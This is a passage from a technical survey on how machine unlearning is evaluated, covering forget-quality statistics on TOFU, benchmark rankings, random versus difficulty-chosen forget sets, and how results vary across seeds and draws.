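| 200 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A model could look almost perfect with 40 questions and fail with 400, even if it is equally far from the reference in both cases. A high p-value from 40 questions mostly reflects the test's limited ability to detect a difference. Scores from forget sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared.

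The same applies to some results in earlier sections. BiForget raised the forget quality of OBLIVIATE from 0.08 to 0.92 on the split with 40 questions. That corresponds to a fall in D from about 0.28 to about 0.12, which is a real improvement. But with 400 questions, a D of 0.12 would give a forget quality of about 0.006.

Reporting D and the number of questions alongside the p-value would help, but results from different splits still wouldn't be fully comparable, because chance alone produces an average D of roughly 0.2 with 40 questions and 0.06 with 400. The test also assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. Their ratios probably rise and fall together, which would make the p-values too high.

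### Rankings under a shared protocol

*OpenUnlearning* also compares eight unlearning methods on TOFU's largest split, with 27 rounds of tuning for each. It combines scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score uses four of the knowledge measures, inverted so that a higher score means less knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely membership inference results match those of the retrained reference. The utility score covers other knowledge and fluency.

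GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, while IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it in two different ways to reply "I don't know". The overall score is the harmonic mean of its parts, so it is low if any one part is low. I calculated the last column from the published forgetting and utility scores.

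| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
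| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Without the privacy score, GradDiff moves from last place to first, and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. The retrained reference model, which defines correct forgetting, has never seen the facts. Its forgetting score is still only 0.31, because a model can do fairly well on some of these measures without knowing the facts. GradDiff scores 0.97, which means that it avoids the correct answers far more than a model that had never seen the facts would. Only the privacy score penalises this, and without it five of the eight methods score clearly higher than the reference model.

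IdkNLL's forgetting score is only 0.08, where the original model scores zero, so its refusals hide knowledge much as those after rejection tuning did.

The ranking that includes privacy also has problems. The developers chose each method's settings based only on forgetting and utility, which favours aggressive settings, so GradDiff with gentler settings might have had a much better privacy score. The privacy score also relies on membership inference, which did poorly in the compression test. SimNPO's lead over RMU is only 0.01.

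*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) combines twelve unlearning methods for image generators and nine measures in one program. All the methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 except SLD, which uses its own variant. The measures cover concept removal, resistance to three kinds of adversarial prompt, image quality, and whether the model keeps other concepts. In a comparison on nudity, Mansi and colleagues found significant trade-offs between removal and image quality. Differences between earlier papers' test conditions had obscured these trade-offs. The individual scores are on a public leaderboard rather than in the paper.

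This removes many of the differences that make published results hard to compare, but any weakness in the test now affects the results for all twelve methods. The basic measure of removal uses I2P prompts, most of which don't produce nudity even in the original model. The program's default settings also come largely from the original papers, so methods tuned for nudity may have an advantage over methods tuned for something else.

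## What a correctly unlearned model does on a random subset

Researchers often test unlearning on a random forget set by counting how many of the removed photographs an image classifier still labels correctly. A model retrained without a random tenth of its photographs still learns what cats look like from the other nine tenths, so it should recognise the removed cats about as well as other cats it has never seen. A low count therefore doesn't indicate good forgetting the way a low residual rate for Van Gogh's style does.

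A model retrained without a random subset scores about the same on that subset as on test data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The reference model, retrained without these photographs, labelled 58.72% of them correctly, compared with 58.63% of the test photographs. The original model had scored 99.40% on the removed photographs because it had memorised them. Correct unlearning should therefore lower that score by about 41 points and no more.

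Some papers define the target accuracy ambiguously. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) defines success as minimising accuracy on the forget set, ideally to the level of a model that never saw the data. It describes that level as either random guessing or normal performance on unseen data, which can be very different. With ten equally common categories, guessing is right 10% of the time, while a good classifier gets about 95% of new photographs right.

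Treating lower scores as better can also change which method ranks first. Li and colleagues ran another CIFAR-100 test with a larger model, whose retrained reference scored 90.78% on the removed photographs. Bad-T, which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set, had the lowest score, 85.82%, which is about five points too low. Gradient ascent came closest to the reference, at 88.80%, but the model had mostly become worse at everything. Its accuracy on test photographs fell from 88.96% to 80.95%, about eight points below its accuracy on the removed photographs.

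### The lemma on random sets

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, state the argument as a lemma. Let |F| be the number of examples in a random forget set, Acc_F the retrained reference's accuracy on them, and Acc_T its expected accuracy on new examples. Then for any gap ε,

Pr[ |Acc_T − Acc_F| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2|F|ε²)

The retrained reference model was not trained on the forget set, so each example in it is like a new draw from the data distribution. Each prediction scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the expected average score is Acc_T. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its expectation.

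For 5,000 random photographs and a gap of 3 points, the limit is

2e^(−2 × 5,000 × 0.03²) = 2e^(−9) ≈ 0.00025

or 0.025%. An unlearned model that scores 20 points lower on 5,000 random removed photographs than on test photographs is therefore almost certainly not behaving like the retrained reference. Small forget sets allow much more variation. The limit falls to 5% only at a gap of about 6 points for 500 photographs and 14 points for 100.

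The lemma requires the researcher to draw the forget set uniformly at random, and the training and test examples must be independent and come from the same distribution. Video frames would violate independence, because the neighbours of a removed frame would stay in the retain set and help the model recognise it.

The lemma describes only the retrained reference, so it doesn't establish the conclusion Mavrothalassitis and colleagues draw, that lowering performance on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance too. A different model could in principle memorise wrong answers for 5,000 photographs and do well on all others. That would still be bad for privacy, since the unusual errors would reveal which photographs someone had asked to delete.

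Matching accuracy on removed and unseen data doesn't prove forgetting either. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' method brought accuracy on the removed photographs within 0.17 points of test accuracy. A strong membership inference attack could still distinguish the removed photographs from unseen ones, scoring 0.749, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Removing a whole class or concept

In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) retrained one CIFAR-10 classifier without a random tenth of the photographs and another without any trucks. The first classifier still recognised 97.42% of the trucks removed from its training data. The second recognised no trucks, labelling 69% of them as automobiles and most of the rest as aeroplanes or ships.

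The table compares these references with an imaginary unlearned model that labels 5% of the removed trucks correctly.

| | Random tenth of all photographs removed | Every truck removed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference's accuracy on removed trucks | 97.4% | 0% |
| Unlearned model's accuracy on removed trucks | 5% | 5% |
| Distance from the reference | 92.4 points too low | 5 points too high |
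| Meaning | Severe damage | Nearly successful removal |

Guessing evenly among the ten labels would give 10% accuracy. A score of 5% on the random subset therefore suggests that unlearning has pushed the model away from the correct answer, which is different from not knowing it.

The right score depends on what remains in the retain set. If a developer removes a random tenth of Van Gogh's paintings from the training data and retrains an image generator, the generator should still be able to imitate his style. That result is correct if the request was to delete those files, but a failure if the request was to remove the style. A request to remove the style covers all of it, so the residual rate should be low even when the test prompts are drawn at random from a list about Van Gogh.

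Even when the forget set is a whole class, an accuracy of zero can be misleading. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested models after random relabelling had cut their accuracy on a removed class to 0% or 1%. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal features, still identified 69% to 92% of the class. Some of this success may come from features the model would have learned without the class, since a model that has never seen a truck could still have features for wheels and metal. The probe's result therefore also needs to be compared with its result on a model retrained without the class.

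### Gradient ascent on random and correlated sets

Accuracy records only right and wrong answers. For a finer comparison, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used KLoM, which Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues defined in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). It compares margins, which measure how strongly a model favours the right label over the others. The tester makes 100 retrained references and 100 unlearned models, collects both groups' margins for one photograph, and sorts each group into a histogram with 20 bins. If P_b and Q_b are the shares of references and unlearned models in bin b, then

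KLoM = Σ P_b × log(P_b / Q_b)

The score is zero when the histograms match, and the calculation caps it at about 12. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues report the 95th percentile for each set of photographs because the average can be good even when a few examples are badly unlearned. They needed more than 80 models in each group for the margin distributions to become stable.

The experiments used nine forget sets from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Three were random samples of 10, 100 and 500 photographs. The other six were chosen using estimates of how much each training photograph affects the model's prediction on every other one. They contain the photographs that lie furthest along the two main patterns in these estimates. Such photographs tend to affect the model in similar ways and to closely resemble photographs in the retain set.

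The experiments covered 35 settings of gradient ascent and 48 of a version that adds ordinary training on the retain set. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. For the most influential photographs, no setting produced any sign of unlearning. On random photographs, some runs of gradient ascent moved the model closer to the references but did significant damage elsewhere. The combined version sometimes worked on one of the correlated sets, but removing that 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

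With only 10 random photographs to forget, some runs of gradient ascent seemed to succeed without breaking the model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". The developer has to choose the right learning rate and stop at the right moment, and needs the retrained references to know when to stop. Reporting the best of 35 settings after seeing their KLoM scores therefore makes the method look more reliable than it is.

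The choice of dataset can be similarly misleading. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, the original model and the reference models barely differ on the removed images. With a tenth of the images removed, the original model's KLoM was 1.79 on the forget set and 1.71 on validation images, so a method that did nothing would appear to succeed. Testing with a prompt that never triggered the concept in the original model has the same flaw.

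A small example from *Ascent Fails to Forget* shows how correlation misleads gradient ascent. A simple classifier has to separate 14 points on a line:

- five negative points at −1
- four positive points at 1
- one negative point at 3
- four positive points at 4

The model's best boundary classifies 13 of the 14 points correctly and misclassifies the one at 3. Suppose someone asks to delete two of the four points at 4. Retraining keeps the same boundary, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. But if the developer combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set, the two deleted points cancel the two that should stay. The boundary then moves to fit only the other ten points and misclassifies both remaining points at 4. Further training on the retain set may not undo this, because the model can get stuck at this boundary.

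The underlying problem is that these methods minimise

retain loss − ρ × forget loss

whereas retraining minimises the retain loss alone, which is the case ρ = 0. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculated the resulting error exactly for linear regression. With one removed example, their formula reduces to

gap between the models' predictions = a / (1 − a) × e, where a = ρk / n

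Here e is the retrained reference's error on the example, n is the number of training examples, and k, the leverage, measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retain set. At a = 0.1, the gap is 11% of the reference's error. At a = 0.5, the gap equals the reference's error, so the unlearned model's error is twice the reference's. Real classifiers follow such formulas only approximately, but a developer could use leverage to spot forget sets likely to cause trouble.

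### Testing a subset without a retrained reference

All of these comparisons need at least one retrained model, and KLoM needs about a hundred. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that needs none. They argue that examples used in training leave a shared trace in the model's weights, so the model's internal activations on them should be statistically dependent. Activations on unseen examples should be closer to independent. The test works as follows:

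1. The tester takes a subset of the forget set, splits it into random halves, and records the unlearned model's activations on both.
2. The tester calculates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the halves. HSIC measures whether similarities among items in one half go along with similarities among their partners in the other, and a value near zero indicates independence.
3. The tester shuffles one half 200 times and recalculates HSIC each time, which gives a distribution of values.
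4. The tester repeats this for photographs known to be in the retain set and for test photographs. If the forget subset's distribution is closer to that of the test photographs, the subset counts as forgotten.

Zhang and colleagues checked the test on retrained models, for which they knew the right answers. They used equal numbers of subsets from the retain set and the removed data. The table shows the test's F1 score when the removed data was a random tenth of the training set. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and AllCNN and ResNet-18 are image classifiers.

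| Dataset and model | 400 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A test that labels every subset "training data" without looking at it would get an F1 of 0.67. Three of the six results for 400 examples are worse than that. With 2,000 examples, all six are better. The test is therefore useful for checking large deletions but not for a person who wants ten photographs removed.

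Zhang and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using subsets of 1,000 images. Unroll is meant to reverse the training steps taken on the forget set, and Sparsity pushes many of the model's weights towards zero.

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Membership inference success | Subsets judged forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% |
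| Random relabelling | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% |

Unroll matches the reference on membership inference but clearly fails the new test. Its accuracy, six points above the reference's, also shows the failure. Random relabelling is harder to interpret because it passes the new test for most subsets, but its accuracy on the removed photographs is more than five points above the reference's. That gap looks like leftover memorisation, so the new test may be missing something that accuracy detects.

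The theory behind the test is also weak. Zhang and colleagues split the dependence for training data into four terms and cancel three of them on the grounds that draws from the two halves are independent, but the same argument would cancel the fourth. Shuffling one half also removes any link between particular pairs. The test evidently detects some effect of training, but this may be how tightly the activations cluster rather than dependence between the halves.

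The test also needs suitable reference photographs, and general damage to a model can be misread as forgetting. Zhang and colleagues tried the test on image generators retrained without a random half of their data, and it reached an F1 of about 0.8 with default settings. The test can therefore help show whether a generator was trained on particular images, but not whether the generator can still imitate their style.

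## How much results change from one random forget set to another

A tester who repeats a random-subset experiment with a new forget set will get a somewhat different result. The new set may be harder to forget, or it may contain more photographs that any model would get wrong. The tester may also have retrained the original model and rerun the unlearning method, and both involve chance. Papers usually report one standard deviation that combines all these sources of variation, so readers can't easily tell how much comes from the forget set.

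### Where the variation comes from

There are four main sources:

- The draw decides which examples the model has to forget.
- The training seed sets the original model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training data.
- The unlearning seed controls any randomness in the unlearning method, such as which wrong labels random relabelling assigns.
- Scoring adds error because the tester only checks a finite number of examples.

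If the tester chooses the draw and the seeds independently, the variances add up:

Var(score) = V_draw + V_train + V_unlearn + V_interactions + V_scoring

The interaction term covers effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, a method might break the model only when one particular forget set is used with one particular starting model. The table shows which repetitions isolate each part.

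| Source | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | The forget set | The original model and the unlearning seed |
| Training seed | The original model | The forget set and the unlearning seed |
| Unlearning seed | The unlearning run | The forget set and the original model |
| Scoring | The examples scored | The finished model |
| Interactions | The draw and both seeds, in every combination | Nothing |

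Varying one source of randomness while holding the others fixed measures that source's own effect together with its interactions with the others. Separating the two requires a full grid of every combination, and five forget-set draws, five training seeds and two unlearning seeds already make 50 runs.

Random forget sets have a further complication. Testers usually score the model on the forget set itself, so a new draw changes both what the model forgets and what the test contains. Fortunately, the second effect is easy to estimate. If the model gets a share p of n examples wrong, scoring alone produces a standard deviation of

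√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A published spread much larger than this needs another explanation.

### Stable references and unstable methods

Fan and colleagues retrained an image classifier without random subsets of CIFAR-10's training photographs, running ten trials for each forget-set size. The table compares the spread in the retrained models' error on the removed photographs with the spread that scoring alone would produce.

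| Share removed | Photographs scored | Average error | Standard deviation (points) | Expected from scoring alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5.85% | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 5.92% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 5.28% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 5.76% | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Scoring can account for nearly all of the variation. The first standard deviation is lower than expected, but ten trials are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the true value were 1.05, an estimate anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5 would be unsurprising.

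For the retrained reference, the variation between random forget sets is mostly the ordinary error of estimating a rate from a limited number of photographs, and a larger forget set reduces it. Fan and colleagues, however, treat the variation as a reason to distrust random forget sets.

The results of some unlearning methods vary much more from one random forget set of 5,000 photographs to another. Boundary shrinking is another method that assigns wrong labels.

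| Method | Average error | Standard deviation (points) | Expected from scoring alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.48% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Random relabelling | 3.59% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 5.08% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Sparsity | 4.34% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Boundary shrinking | 5.72% | 1.42 | 0.33 |
| SCRUB | 12.42% | 19.82 | 0.47 |

SCRUB's standard deviation is about 40 times what scoring alone would produce. Its accuracy varied just as much on the retained photographs (88.31 ± 19.78%) and the test photographs (83.15 ± 17.94%). SCRUB seems to have wrecked the whole model in some of the trials, because differences in difficulty between forget sets would hardly change the model's accuracy on everything else.

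The averages and standard deviations suggest that one or two of the ten runs collapsed. They fit a single collapsed run with an accuracy of 31% to 32% on all three groups of photographs, while the other nine runs had an error of about 6% on the forget set. Two collapsed runs at around 50% accuracy would fit about equally well. In either case, no run had an error near the reported average of 12%.

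The large swings come mainly from the unlearning method rather than the choice of random set, since retraining and SalUn gave steady results on random sets of the same size. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that a good unlearning method shouldn't harm the model with any forget set, including a random one. By that standard, SCRUB's occasional collapse is a failure of the method and should be reported.

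The cause of the collapses is less clear. Fan and colleagues describe the repetitions as both "10 random selections" and "10 independent trials", without specifying whether the seeds changed too. They probably did, because the results also vary a little for forget sets chosen by optimisation instead of chance. SCRUB never collapsed on those sets, but that is weak evidence that the random draws caused the collapses. If SCRUB fails in 10% to 20% of runs whatever the forget set, ten runs in a row will all succeed between 11% and 35% of the time.

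### Comparing methods on the same draws

Asif and Amiri (2025) repeated TOFU's 5% task with five random forget sets, using one seed for each. Their method, OFMU, alternates between steps that increase the error on the forget set and steps that repair the rest of the model. The table gives means and standard deviations for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
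|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.26 ± 0.09 | 0.18 ± 0.12 |
| GradDiff | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.04 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
| RMU | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.02 |
| OFMU | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |

Again, the spread depends on the method. Gradient ascent, which does the most damage, also varies the most.

The gap of 0.01 between NPO and SimNPO is far too small to rank them. But one can't tell from the averages whether SimNPO was slightly better on all five sets or much better on some and worse on others. Suppose two imaginary methods have these scores:

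| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.380 |
| Method B | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.398 |
| B minus A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.018 |

If a reader has only the averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about −0.08 to 0.11, so A might well be better. With the five differences, it runs from about 0.01 to 0.03. The hard draws lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect:

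Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the same approach for ordinary tests of language models. Comparing two models question by question can reveal differences several times smaller than those found by comparing their averages. Asif and Amiri don't give the scores for each draw, so readers can't do this calculation for NPO and SimNPO.

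They do report that rankings can flip between draws, notably for NPO and GradDiff. This isn't surprising, because NPO's average lead is 0.05, and GradDiff would score higher on about a quarter of draws if the two methods' scores varied independently. With one seed per set, the flips could mean that GradDiff is better on some forget sets, or only that it had a lucky run. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also repeated its experiments five times with randomly chosen examples and found that the ranking of the same two methods can flip.

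The standard deviations in the OFMU results are surprisingly small if forget quality is TOFU's usual p-value. The 5% task has 200 questions, and the smallest possible change in the gap between the two models' distributions moves a p-value near 0.4 by about 0.07. A standard deviation of 0.03 would therefore require almost exactly the same gap on all five sets. Asif and Amiri may have calculated the score differently.

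*GRACE* (2026) compared three ways of selecting a smaller set of examples for unlearning, and for each of four unlearning methods the average forget quality differed by at most 0.012. This need not contradict the findings above, because all three select training examples for the same request, whereas a new random draw changes the request itself. The scores were also all between 0.95 and 1, which leaves little room for differences, and averaging over models and datasets would hide any that cancelled out. The selection had a stronger effect on the model's other abilities.

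### Changing every seed at once

In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities. In one task, the model had to forget a random 0.1% of them. They ran each method with ten seeds and measured the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set minus the retrained reference's, so zero is ideal.

For random relabelling on ResNet-18, the difference was −48.89 ± 34.03 points. The standard error is 34.03/√10 ≈ 10.8 points, and with ten runs a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way:

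−48.89 ± 2.26 × 10.8 ≈ −73 to −25

So random relabelling almost certainly pushes accuracy too low on average, but ten runs are too few to tell whether it is 25 points too low or 73. The interval also assumes that the results are roughly bell-shaped, which is doubtful if some runs collapse.

The interval is wide partly because the forget set is tiny. By *SUPREME*'s formula, 0.1% of the collection is 18 photographs, so each one changes the score by 5.6 points. If the unlearned model differs from the reference only by getting wrong some photographs that the reference gets right, scoring alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points. That accounts for only about an eighth of the variance.

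On the study's other model, a vision transformer (ViT), random relabelling was even further from the reference, at −76.67 ± 11.94 points. Scoring alone would produce a spread of about 10 points, so the result on the ViT was fairly consistently bad, while on ResNet-18 it changed a great deal from run to run.

Another method, SSD (selective synaptic dampening), shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retained data. On the ViT, it lowered accuracy by 55.00 ± 37.99 points on the forget set and by 54.09 ± 45.60 points on test photographs. As with SCRUB, the whole model seems to have collapsed in some runs.

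Andreou and colleagues point out that the starting weights, the order of the data, the forget set and the randomness within the unlearning method all changed from seed to seed. The ± 34 points therefore can't be attributed to the random choice of forget set alone. When they tested the removal of whole identities, random relabelling on ResNet-18 scored 0.00 ± 0.00. This doesn't prove that the random draws caused the variation either, because both the unlearned model and the reference presumably recognised none of the removed people, which left nothing to vary.

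*SUPREME* can use separate seeds for training, unlearning and evaluation, and Andreou and colleagues plan to use them to measure how much of the variance comes from each stage. But *SUPREME* also uses the unlearning seed to draw the random forget set, so it would need a fourth seed to separate the effect of the draw from the randomness within the unlearning method.

### Why rerunning the unlearning isn't enough

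Many papers train one original model and then run the unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested how much variation this misses. For each task they trained 75 image classifiers and ran each unlearning method on every classifier with ten unlearning seeds. Each task was to forget a fixed class, so the experiment doesn't measure how much results depend on which random forget set is drawn.

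With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the overall average is

(V_train + V_unlearn / J) / I

Here V_unlearn includes the interaction between the two seeds. Increasing J reduces only the second term. UNSIR is a method that uses artificial noise to damage the model's knowledge of a class, then repairs the rest of its knowledge. Its average variances for accuracy on the forgotten class were 38.6 squared percentage points for training and 22.9 for unlearning. The table shows what these variances imply for different plans.

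| Trained models | Unlearning runs on each | Standard deviation of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

Ten trained models with one run each are much better than a hundred runs on a single model.

Deterministic methods are the most misleading case, because repeated runs on one model give the same result. Lanyon and colleagues corrected the public code for SSD so that it no longer depended on the unlearning seed. The corrected SSD's accuracy on the forgotten class had a training variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 points. Researchers with only one trained model could run it ten times and report a spread of zero. The 21 points may be an overestimate for a well-tuned SSD, though, because Lanyon and colleagues didn't retune it after the correction.

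The training seed isn't always the larger source. When random relabelling had to remove one class from within a broader category, the training variance was 7.2 and the unlearning variance 43.4. Lanyon and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise based on cost:

unlearning runs per model = √((V_unlearn / V_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning))

If the two variances are equal and training takes five times as much compute as one unlearning run plus its evaluation, the formula gives 2.2, which they would round up to three.

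They also ran a small test on TOFU's 1% task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the whole possible range. Fine-tuning each new original model took about ten minutes, so training time is not a good reason to use only one original model at this size.

The same reasoning applies to draws. Even a thousand runs on a single forget set leave V_draw untouched.

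### Small forget sets

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) did vary the random choice of forget set separately from the training seed. Their main experiments used one fixed forget set for each of ten tabular datasets, such as medical and financial records, at each of three sizes. They then repeated everything with five forget-set seeds and five training seeds, which took 3,000 runs.

Their measure M4 compares where forgotten and retained records lie inside the unlearned model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record and ranks that similarity against the same measurement for the retained records. A forgotten record that blends in with the retained ones should have a rank of about 0.5. M4 is the average rank over the forget set.

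If the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each rank has a standard deviation of 0.29, and the average over n records has a standard deviation of 0.29/√n. The table compares 0.29/√n with the spread Cosma and Finke found between forget sets after averaging over training seeds.

| Dataset | Records to forget | Spread of M4 between draws | Expected from the number of records alone |
|---|---|---|---|
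| Heart Disease | 12 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| Wine Quality | 12 | 0.112 | 0.083 |
| Wine Quality | 127 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Adult Income | 1,953 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Diabetes 130-US | 8,141 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The spread between random forget sets reached 0.112 for sets of 12 records or fewer but was at most 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more. The number of records can explain most of the spread for the smallest sets, but something else seems to matter more for the largest, possibly that Cosma and Finke compared each forget set with at most 2,000 retained records. These results concern a model's internal representations, so they don't show how much accuracy would vary.

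Like the statistical independence test, M4 is therefore a poor check on a privacy request that covers only a few records. Results from one small random set are also weak evidence of how an unlearning method performs in general.

The repetition also checked the main conclusion of *RULER*, which rests on another measure, M2. M2 is negative when the forgotten records match the retrained reference's internal representation less well than retained records do. In 21 of the 30 combinations of dataset and forget set size, M2 was negative for all four methods on all five draws. The exceptions weren't limited to small forget sets. On a dataset about electricity prices, with 1,812 records to forget, 5 of the 20 results weren't negative.

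The fixed forget sets hadn't seriously misled Cosma and Finke. Batch size mattered more. When they trained the models on small batches instead of the full dataset at every step, the average M2 became positive for three of the four methods.

### Fixed, repeated and stratified draws

The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same published forget set, as most work on TOFU does. This takes no extra work and makes methods easier to compare, even across papers. But the set is still only one draw, so it doesn't show that a result holds for other sets, and methods tuned on it may do worse on others. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) replaced TOFU's default forget set with harder examples and kept everything else the same. Unlearning scores fell by 10.6 to 14.1, depending on the method.

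Repeated draws do test this, at least for other random sets. The table shows how precisely a tester can estimate the average result if results vary between draws with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Number of draws | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 12.4 points |
| 5 | ± 6.2 points |
| 10 | ± 3.6 points |
| 20 | ± 2.3 points |

Three random forget sets are almost useless for measuring how much a method's results vary. Five are enough to reveal a method that often collapses, but a method that collapses in one run out of ten will show no collapse in five runs 59% of the time. The tester should run every method on the same forget sets and publish the result for each set.

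The main obstacle to testing on several random forget sets is compute, since each set needs its own retrained reference model. Benchmark developers could reduce this burden by publishing ten random forget sets with their reference models. Papers would remain comparable, and readers would also learn how much results vary between sets.

A stratified draw divides the pool into groups, such as classes or levels of difficulty, and takes a fixed number of examples from each. This prevents a forget set from being unusually easy or hard by chance, but the benefit is often small. Suppose a model gets 2% of one half of the photographs wrong and 10% of the other half. With 500 photographs, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of 1.06 percentage points across simple random draws and 1.05 across draws of 250 from each half. Stratifying makes little difference here because most of the variation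 comes from which photographs are drawn within each half.

Stratifying helps more when the forget set contains only a few large units. TOFU's 1% task, for example, has two authors. If half of all the authors are easy to forget, a random draw will pick two easy authors about a quarter of the time and two hard ones equally often, while a stratified draw always picks one of each. The tester can also report the groups separately, since an average can hide a failure on the hard ones. Stratifying only works if the tester can tell in advance which examples are hard.

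None of these remedies makes random sets resemble real deletion requests. A person who asks for deletion wants all of their own records removed, and those records have a lot in common. When Cosma and Finke grouped photographs by the person in them, M4 for the smallest forget sets was 0.94 before any unlearning, compared with about 0.5 for random sets of ordinary photographs. The datasets also differ, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference, but more random draws wouldn't have revealed the gap.

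## Choosing the forget set by difficulty instead of at random

A random forget set contains mostly ordinary examples, which a model can often get right without having seen them. A good average on such a set can therefore hide failures on the unusual ones. Several researchers have chosen forget sets by difficulty instead, but they don't agree on what makes a set difficult. For example, the photographs that one study counts as hardest to forget are much like those another counts as easiest.

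### How strongly the model memorised the examples

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested two properties of a forget set: how strongly the model memorised the examples, and how closely the model's internal representations of them resemble those of the retained examples.

The memorisation score of an example compares many models trained with it and many trained without it:

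memorisation = Pr[right label, trained with the example] − Pr[right label, trained without it]

Suppose models label an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly 99% of the time if they trained on it and 96% of the time if they didn't. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.03. If someone mislabelled a photograph of a cat as a frog, models might predict "frog" 99% of the time if they trained on it and 2% of the time if they didn't. That photograph would score 0.97, because models rarely produce the wrong label without memorising it.

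Zhao and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10's training photographs by this score and made three forget sets of 3,000 each, from the lowest scores, the scores nearest 0.5 and the highest scores. They measured success by a formula they call tug-of-war (ToW):

ToW = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

Each d is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference on that group of photographs, so a perfect match scores 1. For example, the original model labels all of the highly memorised photographs correctly, but the reference gets only 23.4% of them right. The two models' test accuracy differs by 1.4 points and their accuracy on the retained photographs is the same. With no unlearning at all, the score is

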